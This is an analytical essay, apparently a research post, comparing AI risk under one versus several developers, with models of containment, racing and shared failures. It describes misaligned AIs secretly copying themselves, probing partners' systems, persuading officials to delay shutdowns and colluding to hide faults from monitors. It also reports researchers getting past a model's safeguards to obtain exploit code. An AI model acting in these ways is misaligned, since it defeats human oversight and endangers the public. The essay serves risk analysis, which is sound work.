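### Engineered diseases

Barten and Martin rate biology as the domain most favorable to attackers. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, Amodei has also written that attackers currently have the advantage there, although he thinks new technology could change that. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program aims to shift the balance toward defense.

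Buterin thinks fairly ordinary measures could greatly reduce the spread of an airborne disease. He guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut it by a factor of four, immediate notice of infection by a factor of three, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone who would otherwise infect 15 others would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

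These measures work only if people use them almost everywhere. If half the transmission happened in places without them, each infected person would still infect about eight others. A very capable AI might quickly design a better air filter, but somebody would have to manufacture it and install it in schools, buses and homes. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, as in the scenario he is criticizing, the second strongest can install sensors and lamps. This is a fair criticism of that scenario, but it is less reassuring if the attacker needs only a small laboratory while the defenders need to refit a whole country.

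Some biological defenses raise the legal problem again. Barten and Martin mention vaccines that spread from person to person, which might keep up with a fast outbreak but would reach people who had not agreed to take them. Buterin says his biological measures don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or swarms of tiny armed drones. He claims only that the attacker would be unlikely to win suddenly and completely, and he says a biological war between AIs would still be extremely dangerous.

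### Persuasion

A misaligned system would not have to defeat the defenders if it could persuade them not to fight. It could convince an official that a warning was a hoax, or make the people calling for a shutdown look like criminals.

Buterin proposes giving each person an AI adviser that is loyal to them, so that anyone facing a superhuman persuader would have help from an AI only slightly less capable. Most people wouldn't need one at first. If the important decisions happen within a few years, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and senior engineers to have good advisers. He also thinks it helps if people get their information from many different places.

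Christiano's list suggests why this may be harder than it sounds. An attacker needs to persuade only one person who controls an aligned AI, and people can be completely safe from manipulation only by refusing to talk to almost anyone, which most would not accept. A busy official might also stop listening to an AI adviser that was always suspicious.

The adviser also needs to be honest when honesty is unwelcome. A sycophantic one, like most of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI tested in 2025, is unlikely to tell its user that they have been fooled. Asking several advisers may help less than expected. If their mistakes about manipulation were as correlated as the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini (0.77), three opinions would be worth about 1.2 independent ones.

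Barten and Martin call the balance in individual persuasion unclear, which seems right. That balance also affects the other two domains, because an AI that can persuade people to delay a shutdown by a week gives a hacker or a disease another week to do damage.

### What determines c

Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned system to get past existing defenses without anyone stopping it in time. Let h be the chance that those defenses stop it by themselves, even if nobody recognizes the threat. Let d be the chance that, if they don't, someone notices in time, and w the chance that the defenders then win. The containment probability is

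c = h + (1 − h) × d × w

If h is 30%, d is 60% and w is 80%, c is about 64%. Raising w to 100%, so that defenders always win once someone has noticed the system, would raise c to 72%. Raising d, the chance of noticing it, to 90% instead would raise c to about 80%. In this example, defenders who are already strong gain more from better detection than from greater strength.

The evidence that an AI is misaligned also has to convince people. Barten and Martin describe a hypothetical case in which a logistics AI secretly makes extra copies of itself and explores its partners' computer systems. One monitor detects unusual encrypted traffic, and another detects heavy use of computing power. Neither sign proves much alone, but together they lead people to suspect the right system. If the monitors had belonged to companies that didn't share their findings, each sign might have looked like a minor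 fault.

The defenders' share of resources mainly affects w. If the defenders have resources D, the misaligned system has resources A, and each unit of attack takes k units of defense to stop, a simple estimate is

w = D / (D + kA)

With Christiano's split of 99% to 1%, the defenders win 99% of the time when k is 1, and about half the time when k is 100. But if one of five equal developers produces a misaligned AI, that AI might start with closer to 20% of the frontier's computing power. The defenders would then win 80% of the time when k is 1, and half the time when k is only 4. If three of the five systems are misaligned, the two aligned developers have fewer resources than the other three combined. So c is likely to be lower when several developers have failed together.

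If an aligned system is months ahead of a misaligned one, its developer can use it to improve everyone's defenses before the misaligned system has the same abilities. If the misaligned system is ahead, the defenders may never get that chance. Buterin thinks defense is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, which is why he worries about a race to create a single dominant AI.

Suppose there are two developers, one of which has a misaligned system, and c is the chance that the aligned system contains it. Say c is 70% if the developers are level, 95% if the aligned developer has a long lead, and 20% if the misaligned one does. A long lead then improves the odds only if the aligned developer is the leader more than two-thirds of the time. People who expect the most careful developer to lead should therefore want a larger gap, while those who think developers get ahead by cutting corners on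 safety should want a small one.

All of these quantities will change as AI improves. In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, Herd says that such defenses could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far beyond human ability, so they might provide months or years of extra safety. Buterin would reply that the defenders will have superintelligences too. If so, an estimate of c at the critical stage depends on whether aligned systems keep up and whether people let them use their abilities.

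If h is 10%, d is 30% and w is 50%, c is about 24%. If they are 40%, 90% and 95%, c is about 91%. Both sets of inputs are guesses that someone could reasonably hold. The lower set fits a patient system that is ahead of its rivals and good at hiding. The higher set fits a clumsy early attempt by a system no more capable than several aligned ones, in a world that has spent some years preparing.

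## How far the damage from one failure spreads

A misaligned system can do more harm before anyone fights back if it is running everywhere, if people can't manage without it, or if other misaligned systems help it. All three depend partly on how many developers there are.

### Every copy has the same flaw

All copies of a model share its flaws, so if one developer supplied everyone, a flaw in its model would reach every hospital, bank and power company at once. If five developers split the market equally, a flaw in one developer's model would reach a fifth of users.

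Suppose again that each developer has a 10% chance of an alignment failure. On average, flawed systems handle a tenth of all AI work, whether there is one developer or five. But with one developer, there is a 10% chance that all the work depends on a flawed system. With five developers that fail independently, the chance that more than half the work depends on flawed systems is about 0.9%. If half of each developer's risk comes from shared causes, that chance rises to about 5%.

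How much this matters depends on how the harm grows as the flaw reaches more of the work. The table gives the expected harm as a percentage of the worst possible harm.

| How the harm grows | One developer | Five independent developers |
|---|---|---|
| Any flawed system does the maximum harm | 10% | 41% |
| In proportion to its share of the work | 10% | 10% |
| With the square of its share | 10% | 2.8% |

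Scher's urn argument assumes something like the top row. The bottom row fits harms that people can absorb on a small scale. For example, if one hospital closes, patients can go to another.

Identical copies of a model can share a flaw but misbehave at different times. If the flaw appears only when a model controls large sums of money, most copies may never show it. But if a model behaves well only until it concludes that nobody can stop it, thousands of copies might reach that conclusion on the same day. They might be able to coordinate without exchanging messages, because each could predict what the others would do.

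### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike accidentally caused a failure of this kind. Its software watches customers' computers for signs of an attack, and an update to it crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* describes. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crash halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, with effects that lasted into the following week, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

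Microsoft said the CrowdStrike outage did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers include many organizations that run critical services (quoted in Gately, 2024, *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices*). Market share can therefore be a poor guide to how much damage a supplier's failure will do. An AI developer with 1% of the market could cause great harm if its customers included the companies that run the power grid.

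CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. Staff had to fix each one by hand unless they could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Apple and Linux computers kept working because the faulty update was only for Windows.

CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once, and later promised to release such updates in stages. A staged release would probably have limited the damage, because the computers crashed immediately. It would help less with a misaligned model that behaved well for months, because the model would get through every stage.

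### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had to withdraw its best public model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, three days after releasing it. The reason was fear of misuse, not misalignment. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

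On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about whether the order was reasonable. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. It later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. But according to *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown*, David Sacks, who became the White House's AI and crypto czar in 2025, wrote that the order was a last resort after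 Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

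Anthropic withdrew the model quickly. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 9:59 p.m. programs that called Fable 5 got an error message directing them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter article *Grounded*. Anthropic could do this because it controlled access to every copy. Nobody can recall an open-weight model this way, since users can run it on their own computers, out of reach of its developer and governments, as Gordon (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*.

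Customers had several alternatives. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the consulting firm Gartner advised them to choose a replacement model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for each task, and to pause any work that could not tolerate a weaker or different model. It warned that people might have to take back tasks that only a frontier model could do. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, and that analysts expected more companies and governments to consider models from outside the United States. Nobody seems to have counted how many customers switched.

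Gartner thought the immediate effect was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, but Zvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this was long enough for many people to love the model and miss it badly. The episode is good evidence that a government can withdraw a new model when other models can do most of its work, but weak evidence about what would happen to a model that everyone had relied on for years.

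The most convenient replacement, Opus 4.8, came from the same company. A lone developer could also keep an older model ready. This would work well if the fault was in the new model's safeguards, but the older model might share a hidden goal that came from the developer's training method.

A competitor's model might share the fault. Anthropic argued that the government would essentially halt all new frontier releases if it applied the same standard to every developer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, but its tests found the same weakness in several companies' models. Having several developers makes it easier to withdraw a system with a flaw only if at least one competitor has a model without it.

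The replacements also need enough computing power to take on the extra work. If five developers have equal shares and one withdraws its model, each of the others has to do 25% more. If the withdrawn model did 60% of the work, the others have to do two and a half times as much as before.

### When a system is too embedded to withdraw

It makes sense to switch off a suspect system if the harm it is likely to cause is greater than the cost of doing without it. Let q be the chance that the system will cause a disaster if it stays on, H the harm from that disaster, C the daily cost of an outage, and t the number of days until a replacement is ready. Withdrawing the system is worthwhile if

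q × H > C × t

Suppose the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage. If good alternatives exist, an outage might cost $500 million a day for 18 days, or $9 billion in total. Switching the system off is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above about 0.1%. If a sole supplier's system runs much of the economy, an outage might cost $20 billion a day, and building and testing a replacement might take six months. The outage would then cost about $3.6 trillion, and switching off is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 36%.

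Early evidence of misalignment is unlikely to justify a figure as high as 36%, so in practice a sole system becomes too embedded to withdraw long before it is physically impossible to switch off. Many officials would probably wait for better evidence, because switching it off would cause a certain and very visible disaster to prevent one that might never happen. This holds even if H includes human extinction, which would arguably justify any outage.

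Withdrawing a suspect system would be much harder if the people who used to do its work had retired without training successors, or if hospitals or food suppliers could not operate for even a few days without it. The worst case is probably that engineers need the system to build and test its replacement, because they could not then trust the replacement either.

A lone developer could prepare for a failure by keeping a differently trained system running, with enough computers to take over essential services, and by regularly practicing the switch. The spare computers would be expensive and would look wasteful in every year without an emergency. Several competing developers provide some of this spare capacity without anyone planning it.

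Competition alone doesn't give each customer a working backup, though. CrowdStrike had plenty of competitors in 2024, but an airline could not switch suppliers on the morning thousands of its computers crashed. It would have needed a second system already in place.

### Would misaligned systems work together?

Shutting down one developer's system and switching to another's would achieve little if the second system was secretly helping the first. Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how likely this is.

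Drexler argues in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that people could safely use very capable AIs even if they did not trust any single one. One AI might design a vaccine factory, while others earned rewards for finding dangerous steps in the design. The AIs could conceal a fault only if all of them kept quiet. Drexler thinks this would be unlikely if the AIs differed from each other, had narrow tasks, could not communicate freely, and did not remember earlier interactions.

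Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to overcome such obstacles. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argues that superintelligences with different goals could reason about each other's code to work out which promises the others would keep. Humans could not take part because they can't reliably reason about a superintelligence's code. He thinks twenty superintelligences would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

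A simple example shows where the two views part. Twenty AIs each notice a chance to take over. An AI that reports the plot gets a reward worth 1 to it. If all twenty stay silent, the plot succeeds and each gets something worth 1,000. If an AI thinks each of the other 19 has an independent 50% chance of staying silent, silence is worth

1,000 × 0.5¹⁹ ≈ 0.002

so it should report the plot. If it thinks each has a 95% chance of staying silent, silence is worth about 377, so it should join. With only ten AIs, silence is worth slightly more than the reward even at 50%. If all twenty are copies of one model, either all of them stay silent or none do, and silence at 50% is worth 500.

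Drexler's approach works best with many different AIs that can't predict each other, but Yudkowsky expects very advanced AIs to predict each other well. Drexler would also try to keep an AI from having any long-term goal that a takeover could serve, so that it would have little to gain.

Research on pricing gives each of them some support. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish any price cut with a temporary price war. They did this without communicating, so AIs can collude even if nobody lets them talk. But the programs met repeatedly and could see past prices, and Drexler wants to remove both conditions.

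Language models may also favor each other's work without planning to cooperate. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products, research papers and films using descriptions written by people or AIs. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. Together with the finding by Goel and colleagues that AI judges prefer models that make similar mistakes, this suggests that an AI reviewer could be too lenient toward another AI. Neither result shows that models from different companies would take risks to help each other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate, but they all came from OpenAI, so the attack is weak evidence about whether models from different developers would cooperate.

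Companies in 2026 are moving away from the conditions Drexler recommends. They sell agents that remember earlier work, pursue a task for days and coordinate with hundreds of other agents. A lone developer could impose strict limits on memory and communication more easily than several competitors could, since customers like agents that remember things and work together. But a lone developer's agents would probably be more alike, so they could predict each other more easily.

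### Would more than one survive?

Misaligned systems can collude only if several of them exist at the same time. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally argue that we should expect one power-seeking AGI to defeat the rest.

In the simplest version of their model, the first system always wins if its attack takes less time than the second system's lag, or less time than the second needs to prepare a defense. In their example, someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defenses to take days might put the chance that at least one of these conditions holds at 92%. The chance of a single survivor would then be at least 92%.

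Their main reason to expect attacks to be quicker comes from cybersecurity. Suppose a defender's computers have 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. The chance that they find the same flaw is 1%, so the attack nearly always works. If the defender has time to find and fix 90, an attacker that finds one flaw at random fails nine times in ten. More work therefore improves the defense, but the second AGI may not have time to do it.

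In the model, how quickly AGIs become powerful does not by itself change the chance of a single winner, because both systems take the same time. The gap between the two systems does matter, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect it to shrink as more developers try to build AGI. Having more developers therefore makes it more likely that several systems survive. Their example uses a gap of months, which is longer than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026.

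The first AGI in the model attacks its rivals as soon as it can, without offering them a deal. If Yudkowsky is right, the AGI might prefer to bargain, especially if a war would destroy things both sides wanted. Several systems would then survive, but humanity would gain the allies that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for only if some of those systems were aligned and refused to join the deal.

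## Conditions that favor one developer or many

Whether several developers would be safer than one depends mainly on the racing factor r (how much competition multiplies each developer's risk), the common-cause share β (the part of that risk that affects all developers at once) and the containment probability c. A small model can combine all three, but only as an illustration, because its inputs are guesses.

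### Putting the numbers together

If a lone developer has an alignment failure with probability p, and nothing can stop its system, the chance of catastrophe is also p.

With n developers, competition raises each one's chance of failure to rp. A shared cause makes them all fail with probability βrp, which is also catastrophic because no aligned system is left to help. Each developer can also fail through a fault of its own, with probability about (1 − β)rp. As long as any aligned system remains, defenders contain each of these separate failures with probability c.

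If p is small, two of these events rarely happen together, so we can add up their probabilities:

chance of catastrophe ≈ rp × [β + n(1 − β)(1 − c)]

Several developers are safer than one if this is less than p. Dividing by p gives

rβ + nr(1 − β)(1 − c) < 1

The first term comes from shared failures, which adding developers does not prevent. The second comes from separate failures that nobody contains, and it grows with each developer added.

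Since p has dropped out, someone who puts the chance of failure at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% should agree on which arrangement is safer if they agree about r, β and c. This doesn't hold when p is large.

The exact formula, which the figures below use unless they are marked as rough, is

1 − (1 − βrp) × [(1 − q(1 − c))ⁿ − (qc)ⁿ]

where q = (1 − β)rp / (1 − βrp) is each developer's chance of failing on its own when the shared cause doesn't strike. The term (qc)ⁿ covers the case in which every developer fails separately, which also leaves no aligned system.

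Engineers call this way of splitting a risk the beta-factor model. The NRC, which regulates US nuclear plants, lists it in a handbook among its methods for common-cause failures. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies it to groups of AI agents that vote on an answer, and likewise treats the shared part as a number to vary because the agents may share prompts, evidence and training data.

### Five developers against one

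The table shows the chance of catastrophe with five developers when β is 0.5 and p is 10%, so a lone developer would bring a 10% chance.

| Racing factor (r) | If c = 0.5 | If c = 0.9 | c at which five are as safe as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.6% | 6.0% | About 0.69 |
| 1 | 16.9% | 7.5% | About 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 24.8% | 11.2% | About 0.93 |
| 2 | 32.4% | 14.9% | None |

If competition makes nobody less careful, five developers are safer than one when defenders contain more than about four failures in five. When r is 1.5, shared causes alone create a 7.5% chance of catastrophe. The five developers' separate faults can add only about 2.5 points before the group becomes more dangerous than the lone developer, so containment has to be very good. When r is 2, shared causes create the full 10%, and even perfect containment would not make the five safer.

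With r at exactly 1, the condition reduces to

c > 1 − 1/n

and β no longer matters to which side wins. It still matters to how much is at stake, because a high β brings the risk with five developers closer to the risk with one. Once r is above 1, β can decide the question. With r at 1.5, five developers need c to be about 0.88 if β is 0.2, but no value of c is enough if β is 0.8.

### Two developers, but not six

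The same condition gives a reason to agree with Davidson, who says in the discussion under Davidson and Hadshar's note that two projects are probably better than either one or six. If r is 1, two developers are safer than one when c is above 0.5, but six are safer than one only when c is above 0.83. Values of c between these favor two developers but not six. With c at 0.7, p at 10% and β at 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 8.1% with two developers, 10% with one and 13.7% with six.

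This happens because the second developer makes containment possible, while each later one mostly adds another chance of failure. Racing moves the range upward and narrows it. When r is 1.5 and β is 0.5, c must be above roughly 0.83 with two developers and 0.94 with six.

The model uses the same r for two developers as for six, but a more crowded race may be riskier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts the chance of catastrophe at 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The paper's basic model holds the total danger at any given pace fixed regardless of the number of labs, so the whole increase comes from labs choosing to go faster. A single lab would choose the same slow pace that several labs would choose if they coordinated, for a risk of about 6%. Most of the increase in risk therefore comes from adding the second lab, which counts against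 Davidson's view. But the paper's model has no aligned systems that could contain a misaligned one, so it leaves out the main benefit of having a second lab.

### When failure is likely

Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, and forecasters who put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if developers rush through the most dangerous period with almost no safety effort. At the high end, the approximation is no longer accurate, and the best number of developers can be more than two.

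Suppose p is 50%, r is 1, β is 0 and c is 0.9. Two developers both fail a quarter of the time, which leaves nobody to contain either system. The chance of catastrophe is 30% with two developers, 22.7% with four and 24.5% with five. Four is best in this example because a third and fourth developer make it much more likely that at least one system is aligned. As a rough rule, a third developer helps if each developer's separate risk is greater than the chance that containment fails.

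Shared causes remove most of this benefit. If β is 0.5, the best number of developers is three, with a 34% chance of catastrophe compared with 37% for two. Racing between developers also removes most of it. If β is 0 but competition raises each developer's risk from 50% to 75%, the lowest risk any group can reach is about 46%, only slightly below the lone developer's 50%.

### How much a lone developer would have to wait

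*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also illustrates how much r depends on how long a lone developer would wait. Its three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. If they agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months. If the agreement could delay them by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 47%.

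Dividing these figures equally among the labs gives each a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe when racing, 19% with the 12-month delay and 2% with the long delay. The equivalent r is about 1.9 if a lone developer would wait an extra year, and more than 18 if it would wait more than four years. With β at 0.5, five developers would need almost perfect containment even at the lower r.

These results depend on the 75% starting risk, which is an input to the model, and on safety research continuing to make progress during the delay. If it made none, waiting would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, so neither racing nor coordinated labs would slow down. The model also has no foreign rivals, whereas a Western project with China a few months behind could not easily choose the long delay.

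The number of firms affects r in other models too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

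A high r is not inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can change how competition affects safety. A binding limit on the pace of research could bring r close to 1 even if the developers remained separate.

### Different companies, same methods

The most direct estimate of β for AI comes from models that check other models' work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. It calculates that β is about 0.46 if each judge misses 10% of faults. A safety standard for industrial electronics puts β at 0.005 to 0.05 when engineers use deliberately different designs.

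If β for alignment failures were also 0.46, no amount of containment could make several developers safer than one once r exceeded about 2.2. If β were 0.05, the limit would be 20, too high to matter. But the 0.46 figure is another estimate based on wrong answers, not misaligned goals.

Developers could lower β by using different alignment methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that learns early to fake good behavior. It finds that three relatively cheap methods could fail under five of the same conditions: RLHF, a version of RLHF that uses feedback from an AI instead of humans, and training a stronger model with a weaker supervisor. So five companies that each chose a different mixture of these methods could still fail together.

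Two other approaches avoid most of those weaknesses but are more expensive. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but does not pursue goals. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for such approaches because they might fall behind, while a publicly funded project could. Their analysis is exploratory, and nobody has shown that either approach works at the frontier. If their analysis is right, racing raises β as well as r, because it pushes companies toward the same cheap methods.

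In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, because none can then get ahead. This would bring r down toward 1, but β would probably rise because the labs would all be working from the same frontier. In the small model, several developers with r and β both close to 1 are about as safe as one.

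### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the chance that rivals find each other's mistakes, and including it would favor having several developers. If rivals caught a fifth of the separate faults before those faults could do harm, five developers with β at 0.5 and r at 1 would need c to be about 0.75 instead of 0.8. If they caught half, about 0.6 would be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI's exchange in 2025 gives little reason to assume that rivals would catch half.

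Developers also build more than one generation of systems. If each generation carried the same risks, with r at 1 and c at 0.9, the chance of catastrophe over five generations would be 41% with one developer and 32% with five. But a single developer might build fewer generations, or learn more between them. If it built three where five developers would have built five, its total risk would be 27%, making it the safer option. However, some of the danger may come from each month that a capable system is in use, and a developer that waits longer between generations is exposed to that danger for longer.

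When some developers are more careful than others, a merger can raise or lower the risk. Suppose all five developers share a 5% risk from common causes, four have no other risk, and the fifth is careless and has a further 25%. With c at 0.9, the chance of catastrophe is about 7.5%. A merger would change it to 5% if it left one of the careful developers in charge, and to 30% if it left the careless one. The average developer's risk is 10%, but that average is little help in predicting which developer a merger would put in charge.

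Who gets ahead also matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Similarly, in one strategy available to the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company behind always races while the leader sometimes pauses. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that ignores safety, and in its model this team wins the race. If careless developers tend to overtake careful ones, the defenders will be weaker than the misaligned system and c will be lower when they need it, which favors having fewer developers.

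One careful company acting alone may reduce the risk much less than a rule that binds every company. When one of the three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* slows to the coordinated pace, the other two slow down only somewhat. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

The case for having several developers is stronger if a lone developer would be careless. If its chance of failure were 20% while each of five rivals had 10%, the five would be safer with c as low as 0.36. The lone developer's possible carelessness may be the most important omission for anyone judging a particular government's project, since using r means assuming that people know what the lone developer would be like.

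The model treats every uncontained failure as a total catastrophe, although a flaw in one of five competing systems might reach only a fifth of users. Counting the smaller harm would favor several developers. But the model also treats contained failures as harmless, and counting their harm would favor a single developer. If each contained failure did 5% as much damage as a catastrophe, the expected harm with five developers would rise from 7.5% to 8.6% of a catastrophe when r is 1 and c is 0.9.

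The model also assumes that nothing could stop a lone developer's misaligned system, which may overstate the risk of having only one developer. Ordinary security and cautious institutions might stop some failures without help from any aligned AI. If they stopped 30% of failures, five developers with r at 1 would need a c of about 0.86 to be as safe as one.

### What to measure

Each number could change, and researchers could learn more about all of them.

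| Number | A higher value favors | What would change it | What would help to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, a lone developer's chance of failure | Neither while p is small; several developers if p is large and c is high | Better alignment methods, more time, stronger outside assessment | Plant faults in test models and count how many get past the developer's checks |
| r, the racing factor | One developer | Binding limits on pace, longer leads, faster safety research | Compare how long the same developer tests, and what it misses, when rivals are close and when they are far behind |
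| β, the common-cause share | One developer if r is above 1; several if r is below 1 | Different alignment methods, training data, base models and contractors | Count how often the same serious fault appears in several companies' models |
| c, the containment probability | Several developers | Faster detection, early access for defenders, legal authority to act | Run exercises in which defenders must find and stop a misaligned test model without knowing where it is |
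| n, the number of developers | One developer, unless p is large | Mergers, licensing, training costs | Count developers that train their own base models and make their own safety decisions |

β needs particular care because people can measure the same overlap and disagree about what it means. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the choice of models and with the amount of agreement that researchers would expect anyway. Researchers should therefore settle both before they see the results.

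*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends checking any measure of diversity, including a count of companies, against failures that matter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that models checking a piece of software all judge it against the same specification, so none of them will detect an error in the specification itself. Similarly, five developers with the same mistaken idea of good behavior would all fail to notice the mistake.

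Better estimates of c would probably be the most valuable. With five developers, p at 10%, r at 1.5, β at 0.5 and c at 0.9, lowering c by 0.1 adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, while raising either r or β by 0.1 adds less than one point. But c is hard to measure in advance, because defenders who can stop today's models in an exercise may not be able to stop a much more capable system that has learned to hide.
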